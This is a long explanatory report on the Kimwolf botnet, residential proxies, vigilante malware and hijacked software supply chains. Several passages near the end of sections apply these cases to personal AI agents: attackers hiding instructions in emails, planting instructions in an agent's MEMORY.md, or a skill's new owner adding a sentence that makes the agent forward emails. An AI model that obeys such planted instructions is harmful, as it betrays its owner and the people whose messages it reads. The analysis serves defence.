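Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet that had already picked up devices freed from another botnet. By October 2025, Aisuru's operators were moving from DDoS attacks to renting out infected devices as proxies, which Krebs on Security described as a more low-key and sustainable business. That month, they or somebody else used Aisuru to seed Kimwolf, a version for Android devices. Unit 42 attributes both botnets to the same operators, but reporting by Krebs in January pointed to separate groups.

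Benjamin Brundage, a 22-year-old student who founded the security company Synthient, worked out that Kimwolf spread by combining two weaknesses. Krebs on Security (2026) published his findings on 2 January.

One was in the boxes' debugging service, a part of Android that lets an engineer control a device from another computer. The service is meant for manufacturing and testing, and normally requires authorization. Brundage bought several of the models most common in the botnet and found that nearly all came with the service switched on and open to anyone on the same network.

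The other was in the proxy services, which were supposed to forward requests only to the public internet, but customers could get around this restriction. A proxy device sits inside the home, so a customer's requests start from behind the router. An attacker could rent a proxy, connect to the debugging service on the same box or on another device in the home, and install Kimwolf. The router didn't stop this because the proxy software had itself opened the connection to the outside.

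Krebs gives the example of a guest who joins a household's Wi-Fi for a few days with a proxy app on their phone, probably without knowing it is there. By the time the guest leaves, an attacker has used the phone to infect a digital photo frame and a TV box in the house, even though the hosts never installed a proxy.

In early December, Brundage found that new Kimwolf infections matched the addresses IPIDEA was offering for rent. The botnet had almost doubled in a week. By the end of the month it had about two million devices, two-thirds of them TV boxes. Mirai, which searched for devices by trying random addresses, peaked at about 600,000. Kimwolf's operators could instead go through the pool of connected devices that IPIDEA maintained for its customers.

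That pool also made the botnet easy to rebuild. After one takedown of its control servers, Brundage saw Kimwolf grow from almost nothing to two million infected systems within a couple of days. The takedown had cut the operators off from the infected devices, but the debugging services were still open and IPIDEA was still selling a way to reach them.

Businesses had such devices too. The security company Infoblox found that nearly 25% of its customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf targeted, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*.

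### Why address counts mislead

Reports on proxy networks often give numbers several times larger than two million, but most of these are counts of internet addresses. Because the address of a home connection changes, such counts overstate the number of devices, as with Mirai, and they grow the longer the counting continues. XLab, a Chinese research group, had seen a total of 2.7 million addresses but estimated Kimwolf's size at about 1.8 million devices.

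The table compares address counts with other estimates for three networks. The first column uses Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* for Kimwolf, Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* for NetNut, and a claim by Dutch police for ASOCKS.

| Network | Addresses | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Kimwolf | about 12 million in a week | about 2 million devices |
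| NetNut | 33 million in a month | at least 2 million devices |
| ASOCKS | 17 million | 100,000–200,000 victims on average |

A Kimwolf device therefore appeared under about six addresses a week. The gap between the police and Lumen estimates for ASOCKS is so wide that changing addresses may not fully explain it. Lumen, whose estimate was lower, found that ASOCKS had arrangements to resell other services' proxies, and the police figure may include some of those.

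Other errors make counts too low. Several infected devices can share one household address, as a Lumen researcher points out in CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*. Owners also switch their TV boxes off at night, so a count at any one moment misses some devices. Changes over time in one researcher's count are more reliable than the count itself, provided the method stays the same.

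### Repairs, seizures and an arrest in 2026

Brundage had notified 11 proxy companies on 17 December 2025. IPIDEA's security officer replied that the fault was in an old testing module, which the company had taken offline. Brundage thought the fix worked. Oxylabs, another large provider, also changed its system but said it had found no sign that attackers had used its network. Brundage had seen Kimwolf use only IPIDEA. Another IPIDEA employee rejected the claim that the company had benefited from Aisuru.

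These repairs closed the route through some services but did not fix any TV boxes. Brundage said in July that companies that resold the big networks were far slower to act. Meanwhile, other botnets copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

In late January, a Google operation took down dozens of IPIDEA's web domains, and Google removed hundreds of apps that contained IPIDEA's code. IPIDEA had been selling its network under 13 brands, according to *The Light Is Blinking Red*, a paper from the US policy institute IST. Lumen's measurements show that IPIDEA was back at nearly half strength within hours, though for months it had about a quarter fewer devices than before. By early July it had passed its old size, at close to ten million addresses a day.

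It recovered partly by buying access to competitors' devices. Google observed that a proxy company that loses its own devices resells access to another company's while it rebuilds. Customers may hardly notice the change.

On 19 March the authorities seized control servers of the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The largest attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the U.S. Justice Department, some fifty times the size of Mirai's 2016 attack on Krebs. Kimwolf's developers had already prepared for another seizure. A version that Unit 42 found on 3 February looks up the address of its control server in a public blockchain record. No company controls this record, so investigators can't order one to hand it over, as they can order a registrar to hand over a web domain.

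Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on 20 May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States. By August he had been sent to the US, but a new version of the botnet was in use, and it was unclear whether the original group or somebody else was behind it (CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*).

Apparently no one has published a count of the devices still infected with Kimwolf. Seizing a server doesn't remove malware from a TV box or switch off its debugging service, and the later regrowth of Kimwolf's offshoots suggests that many boxes remained available to attackers. In July, Lumen was tracking nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 malicious proxy botnets. It often found several competing programs on one device, so removing one may leave others in place.

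The action against NetNut on 2 July gives a better idea of what remains after a takedown. Security companies had linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. The FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, and its Nasdaq-listed parent company, Alarum Technologies, promised to cooperate. Layer3 Intel found that 78.8% of NetNut's most recently seen addresses turned up on other proxy networks within 14 days. It estimated that about 1.06 million addresses had left the market beyond the usual turnover. An address can reappear because another device in the home runs a different proxy, or because the internet provider has given the address to another household, so the 78.8% probably overstates the share of devices that stayed in use.

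Owners got little help cleaning up their devices. Synthient has a web page that checks whether a visitor's IP address has appeared among Kimwolf's, but it can't identify the infected device. Krebs advised owners of the listed TV boxes to disconnect them for good. As of 8 November, Google had published no removal instructions for the XCPE boxes already sold. Whittaker (2026) warns in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* that if an owner does nothing, their internet provider may block their connection, or the FBI may even visit them.

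### Earlier networks: 911 S5 and BADBOX

The danger to other devices in the home was already known. 911 S5, a proxy service popular with criminals, operated from 2014 to 2022. Researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada warned in 2022 that its customers could explore the local network around an infected computer and reach shared files. IPIDEA and its resellers still allowed such access more than three years later.

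911 S5 closed a week after Krebs published an investigation of it. Its operators claimed that a hacker had destroyed its customer records. In 2024 the US government sanctioned the service's alleged creators, and the authorities arrested one of them. Brundage and Riley Kilmer, the founder of Spur, think IPIDEA is a later version of 911 S5. Kilmer's evidence includes the name of a sister service, 922 Proxy, which IPIDEA marketed as an alternative to 911 S5. The name and marketing may show only that IPIDEA wanted 911 S5's customers.

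BADBOX resembles XCPE more than Kimwolf. Researchers identified it in 2023 on Android devices that had been infected before sale. After Germany disrupted it in 2024 by redirecting the traffic of infected devices, its successor, BADBOX 2.0, grew to more than ten million devices. Its operators also infected devices during set-up by requiring owners to download malicious apps. Google sued 25 unnamed defendants in July 2025, but by November 2026 there was a BADBOX 3.0. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) describes this version.

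Kimwolf relied on a careless manufacturer and a proxy service with a faulty check, rather than on a corrupt manufacturer. Both approaches can be used on the same devices. In January 2026 Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into the control panel of BADBOX 2.0 (Krebs on Security). If so, they could have taken over millions of devices that someone else had infected.

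### Half-consent to a forgotten agent

A personal agent is more like an app that pays for bandwidth than an infected TV box, because its owner knows about the program and chose it for what it does. With both the agent and the app, the owner agrees once, in general terms, and the program relies on that permission for months. Somebody who shares "unused bandwidth" doesn't approve each stranger who rents it, just as somebody who chooses "allow always" so that an agent can sort a folder doesn't approve each command it will run later, including any that an attacker has hidden in an email.

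Owners who have forgotten an agent won't withdraw the permissions they gave it. Permissions that expired after a few months would cut off a forgotten agent automatically, but they would also interrupt agents that people depend on, and owners who chose "allow always" to avoid questions might renew everything without reading it. LG's and Samsung's bans on proxy components don't depend on the owner's attention. Bans suit those components, which a television doesn't need, better than they suit access to email or files, which is the reason for having an agent.

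People who write to an agent's owner haven't agreed to let a program read their messages, and others in the household may not know that the agent exists. An agent on a home computer runs behind the router but reads material from outside, so an attacker who misleads it may be able to reach other devices in the home, as Kimwolf's operators did through proxies. An owner who gave the agent access to email may not have realized that it could also reach the family's storage box. Krebs recommends putting visitors' phones on a separate guest network. Doing the same with an agent would limit what it could reach if misled, but would also cut it off from any files on the main network that the owner wanted it to use.

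## Hajime and BrickerBot: rivals, vigilantes and destroyed devices

Kimwolf's operators had to compete for their TV boxes because other botnets soon copied their method. Vigilantes have also broken into insecure devices to lock criminals out, sometimes by destroying the device, and police now remove malware remotely with a judge's permission. Owners usually have no say, and their devices are often as easy to infect afterwards as they were before.

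### Why malware removes other malware

A camera or router has little memory and a single internet connection. If two bots on it flood different targets, each gets only part of the bandwidth. A new bot therefore shuts down its rivals and then tries to block further access, so that nobody can shut it down in the same way. According to *Overlords of the Internet* (McMillan, 2025), such devices can often join only one botnet at a time.

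Mirai removed other malware from the devices it infected in 2016, and its descendants still do. In March 2026, Nokia researchers described a new variant that had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and was removing other malware from them. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) notes that the researchers published a day before the authorities announced the seizure of Aisuru's and Kimwolf's control servers.

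C0XMO, which Fortinet discovered the same month, is a variant of Gafgyt, also called Bashlight, which competed with the original Mirai. It gets in through a 2021 flaw in DD-WRT, alternative router software that many owners install themselves. *IoT Botnet C0XMO Adds Competitor-Killing Capability* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one oversized network message is enough to exploit the flaw, without a login. Daily Security Review's *C0XMO Botnet Exploits DD-WRT CVE-2021-27137, Evicts Rival Malware* reports that C0XMO then shuts down rival bots and tools that professional security testers use. It also infects video recorders and Android devices.

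Proxy programs can share a device more easily, as GreedyRat's do, because each needs only some of the bandwidth.

### Who took RapperBot's devices

In August 2025, US authorities charged the alleged operator of RapperBot, a botnet that launched DDoS attacks for paying customers, and seized its control servers. This left up to 95,000 infected devices without an operator. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer quoted by McMillan, said that rivals rushed to take them over and that Aisuru got more than a quarter.

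A reboot would not have kept the devices free of malware for long. Reinfection generally takes only minutes, Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Aisuru's largest attacks grew from about 11 terabits per second in May to nearly 30 in early October.

It's less clear how much of that growth came from RapperBot. A researcher at Lumen told CyberScoop that the seizure and arrest paved the way for Aisuru and Kimwolf to reach full strength. Lumen saw Aisuru grow from 50,000 to 200,000 bots a day in September, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. A quarter of RapperBot's devices would account for only about a sixth of that increase, and even all 95,000 would not account for all of it. Aisuru may have gained more from losing a competitor for newly found devices than from the devices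 RapperBot left behind.

### Hajime: a botnet that never attacked

Hajime appeared in October 2016 and spread much as Mirai did, by trying default passwords over Telnet. But it contained no code for DDoS attacks, and nobody has recorded it attacking anyone. Its author left a message on infected devices claiming to be a white hat, a hacker who breaks in to improve security.

As soon as Hajime infected a device, it blocked four ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections. They included the usual Telnet port and the port for the router-management service that Mirai exploited in November 2016. Blocking them kept Mirai out, but a criminal would have blocked the same ports to protect a new bot from rivals.

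The best measurements of Hajime come from *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues. Hajime had no control server. Its bots found each other through BitTorrent's public file-sharing network, by looking up an entry whose name changed every day in a predictable way. The researchers worked out the names and looked up the same entries every 16 minutes from late January to the end of May 2018. They then contacted each bot and recorded its public key, a long random number that it generated when it started. Counting keys is more accurate than counting internet addresses because several bots can share one address. In South Korea, for example, 20 bots could share a single address.

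Hajime had about 40,000 active bots until 24 March, when its author added an exploit for MikroTik routers. Within a day and a half it had more than 93,000. In May a second exploit, for another make of router, raised the number to a peak of 95,746, but by the end of that month it had fallen to about 42,000.

Hajime's bots turned over quickly, with a median lifetime of about five hours. Herwig and colleagues saw 10.5 million keys in four months, but there were far fewer devices, because a bot generated a new key whenever its device restarted or Hajime's main program was updated. Reboots don't neatly explain the short lifetimes. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a month in rich countries and once a day in poorer ones, yet bots in the United States disappeared sooner than those in India or Brazil.

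About 74% of the bots had a processor of the same type, a version of MIPS. The researchers also looked up the bots' addresses in Censys's scans to identify the devices. MikroTik's share rose from under 1% the day before Hajime's author added the MikroTik exploit to 80% the day after. The botnet only about doubled in size, so the 80% can't be MikroTik's share of all the bots. It probably reflects which devices Censys could recognize. Cameras are hard to identify this way because they share an address with the home's router.

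Hajime probably did little for the security of these devices. It blocked four ports, but not the web ports that the MikroTik exploit used or the WinBox port that miners began to exploit that summer. At first, a restart removed Hajime and its blocks, and the old password worked again. From 26 March 2018, Hajime could start again after a reboot on bots with the most common type of processor, but in mid-April half of all bots still disappeared within about seven hours. In the infection model, Hajime reduced the number of devices available to Mirai only while it was running on them.

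Hajime also created a new danger. Updates to its main program reached nearly all the bots of a given type within about a day, so its author, or anyone who stole the key used to sign the updates, could have sent out attack code just as quickly. Device owners had only the anonymous author's word that this would not happen.

### Welchia and Wifatch: attempts at repair

Welchia, a worm from August 2003, tried to make a lasting repair. It entered Windows computers through the flaw that the Blaster worm was exploiting, deleted Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. The patch protected a computer against both worms. But Welchia generated so much traffic searching for more computers that it clogged company and government networks, including some that had so far coped with Blaster.

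Wifatch, which the security company Symantec described in 2015, infected tens of thousands of routers and other devices. It removed other malware, turned off Telnet and left a message asking owners to change their password and update the device. The message appeared only to someone who tried to log in over Telnet, which few owners do. On most devices, Wifatch and its protection lasted only until the next restart.

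### BrickerBot: destroying devices to save them from botnets

BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, began the project in November 2016 and called it Internet Chemotherapy. The program scanned for vulnerable devices, broke in and "bricked" them, filling their storage with random data so that they could no longer start.

Janit0r considered insecure devices an immediate threat to the internet and thought harsh treatment was justified. Silicon UK reported that BrickerBot supposedly tried to secure a device first and destroyed it only as a "plan B" if that seemed unlikely to work. Janit0r claimed to have disabled 200,000 devices by January 2017, more than two million by late April, and more than ten million by December, when Janit0r announced their retirement.

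Nobody has confirmed any of these totals, and F5's *BrickerBot* treats the last one as a claim. The security company Radware caught BrickerBot attacking its decoys in April 2017, so the malware existed. But decoys can't show how many real devices it destroyed, and from outside, a destroyed device looks the same as an unplugged one. Ten million would be about 17 times Mirai's peak. That is possible over a year, since Mirai's figure counts only the devices infected at one time. But Janit0r's log may also have counted devices that survived the attack.

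Some of the other claims would be easier to check. According to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*, Janit0r left a farewell message on hundreds of routers, listing internet outages that BrickerBot had caused. One of the posts archived in *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (nyoshimizu, 2018) is about an incident at the Canadian provider Rogers. A provider could compare the list with its own records, although a matching date wouldn't prove who caused the outage.

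The damage from two later attacks is better documented. In June 2019, malware called Silex wiped about 2,000 devices within hours. In October 2023, an attacker disabled more than 600,000 routers at a single US internet provider over three days, and the provider had to replace them. Lumen, which investigated, saw about half of the provider's modems disappear from internet scans. BrickerBot's damage would be much harder to distinguish from the normal disappearance of old devices because it was spread over many networks and months. Nobody has established who attacked the US provider or why, so the attack is evidence of how much harm this method can do, but it doesn't tell us about vigilantes' motives.

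Destroying a device permanently removes it from the pool of potential hosts, which Hajime never did. But the owner has to pay for a new one, may lose internet and telephone service until it arrives, and could easily buy another insecure model. If BrickerBot reduced the supply of vulnerable devices, the effect did not last. Aisuru had about 300,000 hosts in 2025, and Kimwolf had two million by the end of that year. Janit0r also let other criminals use BrickerBot's attacks by publishing its source code, which reportedly exploited at least one flaw that had no fix.

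### Removal with a judge's permission

US investigators also change strangers' devices without asking first, but they need a warrant. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorize remote searches of computers across the country. The investigation must concern intentional damage to computers, as defined in the main US hacking law, and the damaged machines must be in at least five judicial districts. "Damage" includes any impairment of a system or its data, so a computer infected with malware counts as damaged even if it still works.

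The FBI used this rule against PlugX, spying software that the US government attributes to hackers paid by China. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains that French police had gained access to the control server for one version of PlugX, and that this version had a built-in command to delete itself. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French asked for its internet address and sent the command if the computer was in the United States. The FBI had first tested the command to check that it did not affect the owner's files and programs.

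The FBI obtained the first warrant in August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI obtained nine in a row because it kept finding infected computers. The Justice Department says the operation cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks before it ended on 3 January 2025. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but many computers would have used several addresses in that time, so it's unclear what share of the infected computers the FBI reached.

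The command removed PlugX from the computer, but a previously infected USB stick could bring it back. This version spread on USB sticks, and the warrant covered only files on the computer.

The FBI's router operations did try to keep attackers out. In January 2024 the FBI deleted malicious files from hundreds of Ubiquiti routers that still had their default passwords, and blocked remote access to the routers' settings. Criminals had infected the routers with malware called Moobot, which Russian military intelligence then used to install its own spying tools. Owners could undo the block with a factory reset, which was also the first step the FBI advised them to take. The Justice Department warned that a reset without a new password would leave the router open to reinfection.

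In April 2026 the FBI acted against what was apparently the campaign that had collected Microsoft Office logins through old routers. The FBI sent commands to thousands of TP-Link routers that restored their normal internet settings and blocked the attackers' original way in. Again, owners could reverse the changes. The Justice Department advised replacing routers that no longer get updates.

The latest removal was in November 2026, when the FBI and its partners cleared Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. The malware gave ransomware groups a way into victims' computers. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), it had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Shadowserver Foundation helped internet providers find and notify affected owners, many of whom still had to clean their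 systems.

### Repair without the owner's consent

Vigilantes could argue that the FBI doesn't ask owners for permission either. SecurityWeek noted that the owners of the PlugX computers didn't know about the operation, and iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* makes the same point about the TP-Link routers. In the PlugX case, the FBI asked to delay notifying owners until 11 January 2025 because it feared that publicity would let the hackers change the malware. It then relied on internet providers to pass the notice on, and some notices probably went unread.

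A judge limited what the FBI could change and for how long, and an owner whose computer was damaged would know whom to complain to, but Janit0r's victims had neither protection. Owners may object even to careful work by a stranger. Most of those who contacted Alexey, the self-declared repairer of MikroTik routers, apparently did.

The evidence that vigilantes leave devices safer is therefore weak. Welchia could install a real fix, but it did serious harm to other people's networks. Hajime and Wifatch usually protected devices only briefly, and BrickerBot made devices safe only by leaving them unusable. Court-approved removal does much less harm, but it is slow, reaches thousands of machines while botnets have millions, and often leaves the lasting repair to the owner. The FBI has not reported in any of its announcements how many of the cleaned machines were still clean months later.

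Personal agents would be harder to clean remotely than computers infected with PlugX. The warrant barred the FBI from collecting the computers' contents, but the FBI could still delete PlugX because its files were easy to tell apart from the owner's. If an attacker has added instructions to an agent's MEMORY.md, somebody has to read the owner's notes to find them. Deleting the whole file would also remove everything the agent had stored about its owner's work. And if a neglected agent causes trouble without a break-in, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) probably doesn't apply, because nobody has damaged the owner's computer.

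## The Great Suspender and event-stream: abandoned software bought or taken over

Botnet operators, vigilantes and the FBI all had to find a way into other people's devices. Someone who takes over a popular program doesn't have to, because its users' machines already accept updates from whoever publishes it. Many small programs depend on one unpaid maintainer who has lost interest. If that person sells the program or gives it away, the new owner can put malware in the next release, and the ordinary update system will deliver it to people who trusted the previous owner.

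### The Great Suspender

The Great Suspender, a free Chrome browser extension with about two million users, saved memory by pausing unused tabs. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) recounts that the extension's creator, Dean Oemcke, left the project in June 2020 and transferred both the public source code and the right to publish the extension in the Chrome Web Store. Oemcke's announcement mentioned a purchase but did not identify the buyer.

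In October the new owner published a release that didn't match the public source code. The release downloaded a script from an outside domain and ran it in the browser. The script posed as Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool for measuring website traffic. The owner had also given the extension permission to intercept web requests, so the script could have collected passwords. Nobody has confirmed that it did, because the server sent a harmless version to anyone who requested the script directly.

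Few users noticed. Most extensions update silently, but The Great Suspender warned its users first because an update could disrupt their paused tabs. Out of boredom, McConnell looked for a list of changes and found other people's warnings. Users who understood the danger usually uninstalled the extension and left the discussion, and newer messages buried their posts.

A month later the owner published a clean release, but most installations kept the hostile one, apparently because it had switched off automatic updates. Google removed the extension from users' browsers on 4 February 2021, four months after the hostile release and a month after news sites reported the problem.

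### event-stream

event-stream is a package, a piece of ready-made code that developers include in their own programs. They download it from npm, a public registry for the JavaScript language. According to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, it averaged about two million downloads a week in 2018, and more than 1,500 other packages depended on it. (Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.)

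In August or early September 2018, a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to maintain the event-stream package. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and handed over the publishing rights for free. In *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), Tarr explained that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package" once it stops being fun, and that sharing publishing rights with helpers was a common custom. The security company Snyk notes that Tarr no longer had publishing rights after the handover, so he could not have withdrawn a bad release himself.

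The attack relied on npm's normal rules for choosing versions. After some harmless improvements, right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6, which depended on any version of a second package, flatmap-stream, compatible with 0.1.0. On 5 October somebody published flatmap-stream 0.1.1, with malicious code hidden inside. Many projects accepted any version of event-stream compatible with 3.3.5, so their next installation could bring in 3.3.6 and the malicious code even though their developers had changed nothing. By then right9ctrl had removed flatmap-stream from the newest version of event-stream, 4.0.0, so anyone who inspected only that version would have found nothing wrong.

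The attacker was targeting only one of these projects, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. The malicious code was encrypted, and the key was Copay's package description, so in any other project the decryption failed without an error. When Copay's developers built a release, the code inserted itself into the app. On users' devices, it looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* reports that Copay versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

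The attack came to light because its code used an outdated encryption function. On 29 October a developer reported an unexpected warning about that function in an unrelated tool, and another developer traced the warning to event-stream three weeks later. npm removed the malicious versions on 26 November, 52 days after the hostile code appeared.

### Purchases, gifts, expired names and stolen accounts

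WordPress plugins have changed hands in the same way. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* describes the sale of Essential Plugin, a business that had more than 30 plugins and had seen its revenue fall by 35–45%. Its founders listed it on the online marketplace Flippa, and a buyer known as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for it in early 2025. The buyer's first change to the code, on 8 August, added a backdoor, a hidden way in. The release notes mentioned only a compatibility check. Eight months later, the buyer used the backdoor to insert spam shown only to Google's indexing program.

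| Program | Installed base | Change of control | Hostile code published | Action against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | about 2 million downloads a week | gift, August–September 2018 | 5 October 2018 | 26 November 2018 |
| The Great Suspender | about 2 million users | sale, June 2020 | October 2020 | 4 February 2021 |
| Essential Plugin | about 400,000 installations | sale, early 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
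| QuickLens | 7,000 users | apparent sale, 1 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | by March 2026 |

QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with images, was never really abandoned. The Hacker News (2026) reported that its developer offered it for sale two days after publishing it.

A buyer can also acquire a web address instead of a program. Websites loaded a script directly from the domain polyfill.io. An attacker bought the domain and the project's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and could then change the script on all those websites without publishing an update. *MavenGate*, a case in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, required no sale, because a newcomer could register expired domains and abandoned usernames to gain control of the packages linked to them.

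When an account is stolen, its legitimate owner may notice and object. In 2024 attackers took over five WordPress.org developer accounts whose owners had reused passwords from other sites, according to Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Better login security can prevent such thefts, but it can't stop an owner from willingly handing over an account.

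Handovers seem to be less common than theft. Of the 18 incidents in the retrospective survey, five began with phishing and only two or three with a handover. One handover involved XZ Utils, a compression tool whose maintainer gave a stranger access after a long pressure campaign. The survey covers only code that other developers build on, so it doesn't show how common each is among browser extensions or WordPress plugins.

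Break-ins have also affected more WordPress sites than the Essential Plugin sale did. In June 2026, attackers tampered with scripts behind several popular plugins and planted backdoors on as many as 1.2 million sites, according to *Attackers Hijack Popular WordPress Plugins to Deploy Backdoors* (Mascellino, 2026).

### What an installed base costs and earns

Two sales give a rough price per installation. In 2017 a buyer paid $15,000 for Display Widgets, a WordPress plugin with 200,000 installations, which is 7.5 cents per installation. The buyer used it to insert advertisements for payday loans. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports that Essential Plugin's plugins had 400,000 installations in total, so a six-figure price works out to between 25 cents and $2.50 each. Some of that money bought a business with paying customers. The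 price per website was also higher, because one site can have several of the plugins.

The buyers' earnings are harder to establish. If each device earned half a cent a day, roughly what the largest MikroTik mining account and the GreedyRat botnet made, the buyer of Display Widgets would have recovered the purchase price in 15 days and the buyer of Essential Plugin in 50 to 500 days. Access to a website or browser may well be worth more than a router's spare capacity. In the event-stream case, the attacker targeted wallets above a minimum balance worth about $650,000 at October 2018 prices, so stealing from one of them would have made millions of useless downloads worthwhile.

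A free extension with no income is worth little to an honest buyer, who would have to recover the price through advertising, donations or paid features. The highest offer may therefore come from someone who plans to abuse it. The developer may also be glad to stop maintaining the extension. McConnell describes how Hugo Xu, worn out by maintaining two ad-blocking extensions, sold them to an undisclosed group of developers, who immediately began collecting the personal data of more than 200,000 users.

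### Fast updates deliver fixes and malware alike

Automatic updates shorten patch lag, but they deliver hostile releases just as quickly. The survival curve S(t) for security fixes also applies to hostile releases, so a share 1 − S(t) of the machines has installed the malware by time t after its release.

The table compares two groups of machines that install updates at a constant rate. One has a half-life of 12 hours, as automatic updates might achieve, and the other has a half-life of ten days.

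| Half-life | Still lack a fix after 24 hours | Hit by a hostile release withdrawn after 6 hours | Hit by one withdrawn after 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 25% | 29% | nearly 100% |
| 10 days | 93% | 2% | 97% |

Delaying updates helps a lot if somebody catches the hostile release within hours. In April 2026, attackers compromised the update system of Smart Slider 3 Pro, a plugin with more than 800,000 installations, and automatic updates delivered the malware for about six hours before anyone noticed, according to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*. But the hostile code lasted 52 days in event-stream and months in The Great Suspender and Essential Plugin, so waiting ten days to update would have spared hardly anyone.

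Slow updating also leaves users exposed every time a publisher fixes a serious flaw. HostingAdvice reports that attackers exploit nearly half of high-impact WordPress flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. Most programs eventually need security fixes, and few are taken over by someone malicious, so automatic updates are probably still the better choice for maintained software. An abandoned program gets few fixes, and a new owner can still send updates to its users, so uninstalling it is safer than either updating or refusing to update.

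### Defences and their limits

Telling users about a new owner would let them reconsider using the plugin. WordPress.org doesn't do this, according to anchor.host. *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner* allows the owner of a plugin with fewer than 10,000 users to transfer it without asking anyone. Owners of larger plugins email the directory's staff, according to mysites.guru. A supporter of notices, quoted in WP Tavern's *Should WordPress Notify Users of Plugin Ownership Changes?*, expected them to catch "MAYBE half of the changes". A seller can hand over a password or sell the whole company without changing the listed owner. Users who neglect their sites are also unlikely to read the notice.

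Reviewing each release doesn't depend on the user's attention. Since June 2026, WordPress.org has held every new release in its directory before sites can install it. Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress sites, measured a wait of about 24 hours in early July and less than seven hours from 16 July. During the wait, several AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes, and WordPress.org blocks releases that they rate as high-risk, according to *Automated Security Review*. In November, WordPress.org stopped backdoors in six plugins before delivery, after somebody hijacked a developer's account (Dobler, 2026, *WordPress.org stoppt Hintertüren in sechs Plugins vor der Auslieferung*).

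The wait would achieve little without the review. Users can't notice a release misbehaving until they can install it, and Essential Plugin's backdoor did nothing visible for eight months. A reviewer might have questioned why a compatibility check needed 191 new lines of code.

But the review covers only the official directory, and companies usually deliver paid plugins themselves. *Rank Math PRO WordPress Plugin Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers put malware into copies of one paid plugin, Rank Math PRO, on 15 and 16 October.

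A review can also miss code that arrives later. *WordPress Plugins Compromised Without a Single File Change* (Mascellino, 2026) describes attackers who got into sites through a data feed that the plugins read. QuickLens contacted a server every five minutes for new code, so its files looked almost harmless. Google was introducing a ban on such remote code when it removed The Great Suspender, but five years later QuickLens used a workaround to run it.

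Developers can instead pin a version, accepting only that exact release. A project that had pinned event-stream 3.3.5 would have avoided the attack. It would also have missed any later fix until somebody updated the pin, ideally after reading the new code. Websites often can't pin a version of a live script they load from another company's domain.

Digital signatures show that an update came from whoever holds the publisher's key. They can reveal that an outsider altered a file in transit, but someone who buys the program from its publisher gets the key too, and an attacker inside the publisher's systems may be able to use it. MacDonald's *WordPress Supply Chain Attacks* reports that backdoored updates from three plugin companies had valid signatures.

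None of this gives a tired maintainer a reason to keep going. Tarr proposed paying maintainers or having the companies that use a package help maintain it.

### Agent skills as a supply chain

A hostile buyer could misuse skills, the add-ons that give an OpenClaw agent new abilities, much as they could misuse plugins. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) describes a typical skill as a label that helps the agent decide when to use it, written instructions for the model, and supporting files that can include scripts. Users install skills by community developers from a marketplace. A new owner might not need to add any code. They could add one sentence to the instructions telling the agent to forward certain emails, and a scanner built to find malicious code might miss it.

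The case for expecting such takeovers rests on the history of extensions, packages and plugins, as the available figures on skills don't measure takeovers. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the technology company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious or have changed hands.

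Tools that were malicious from the start are a separate problem. The Hacker News reported that one Chrome extension, "Chrome MCP Server", posed as an AI automation tool and gave attackers remote control. Checking a publisher's record before installation may expose a tool like that, but it would not reveal that the author of a good skill will sell it a year later.

Agents that fetch their instructions live have the same weakness as the websites that relied on polyfill.io. For example, a new owner of Moltbook's domain could change the instructions of every subscribed agent within half an hour, even if the agents' human owners had pinned every skill to a fixed version.

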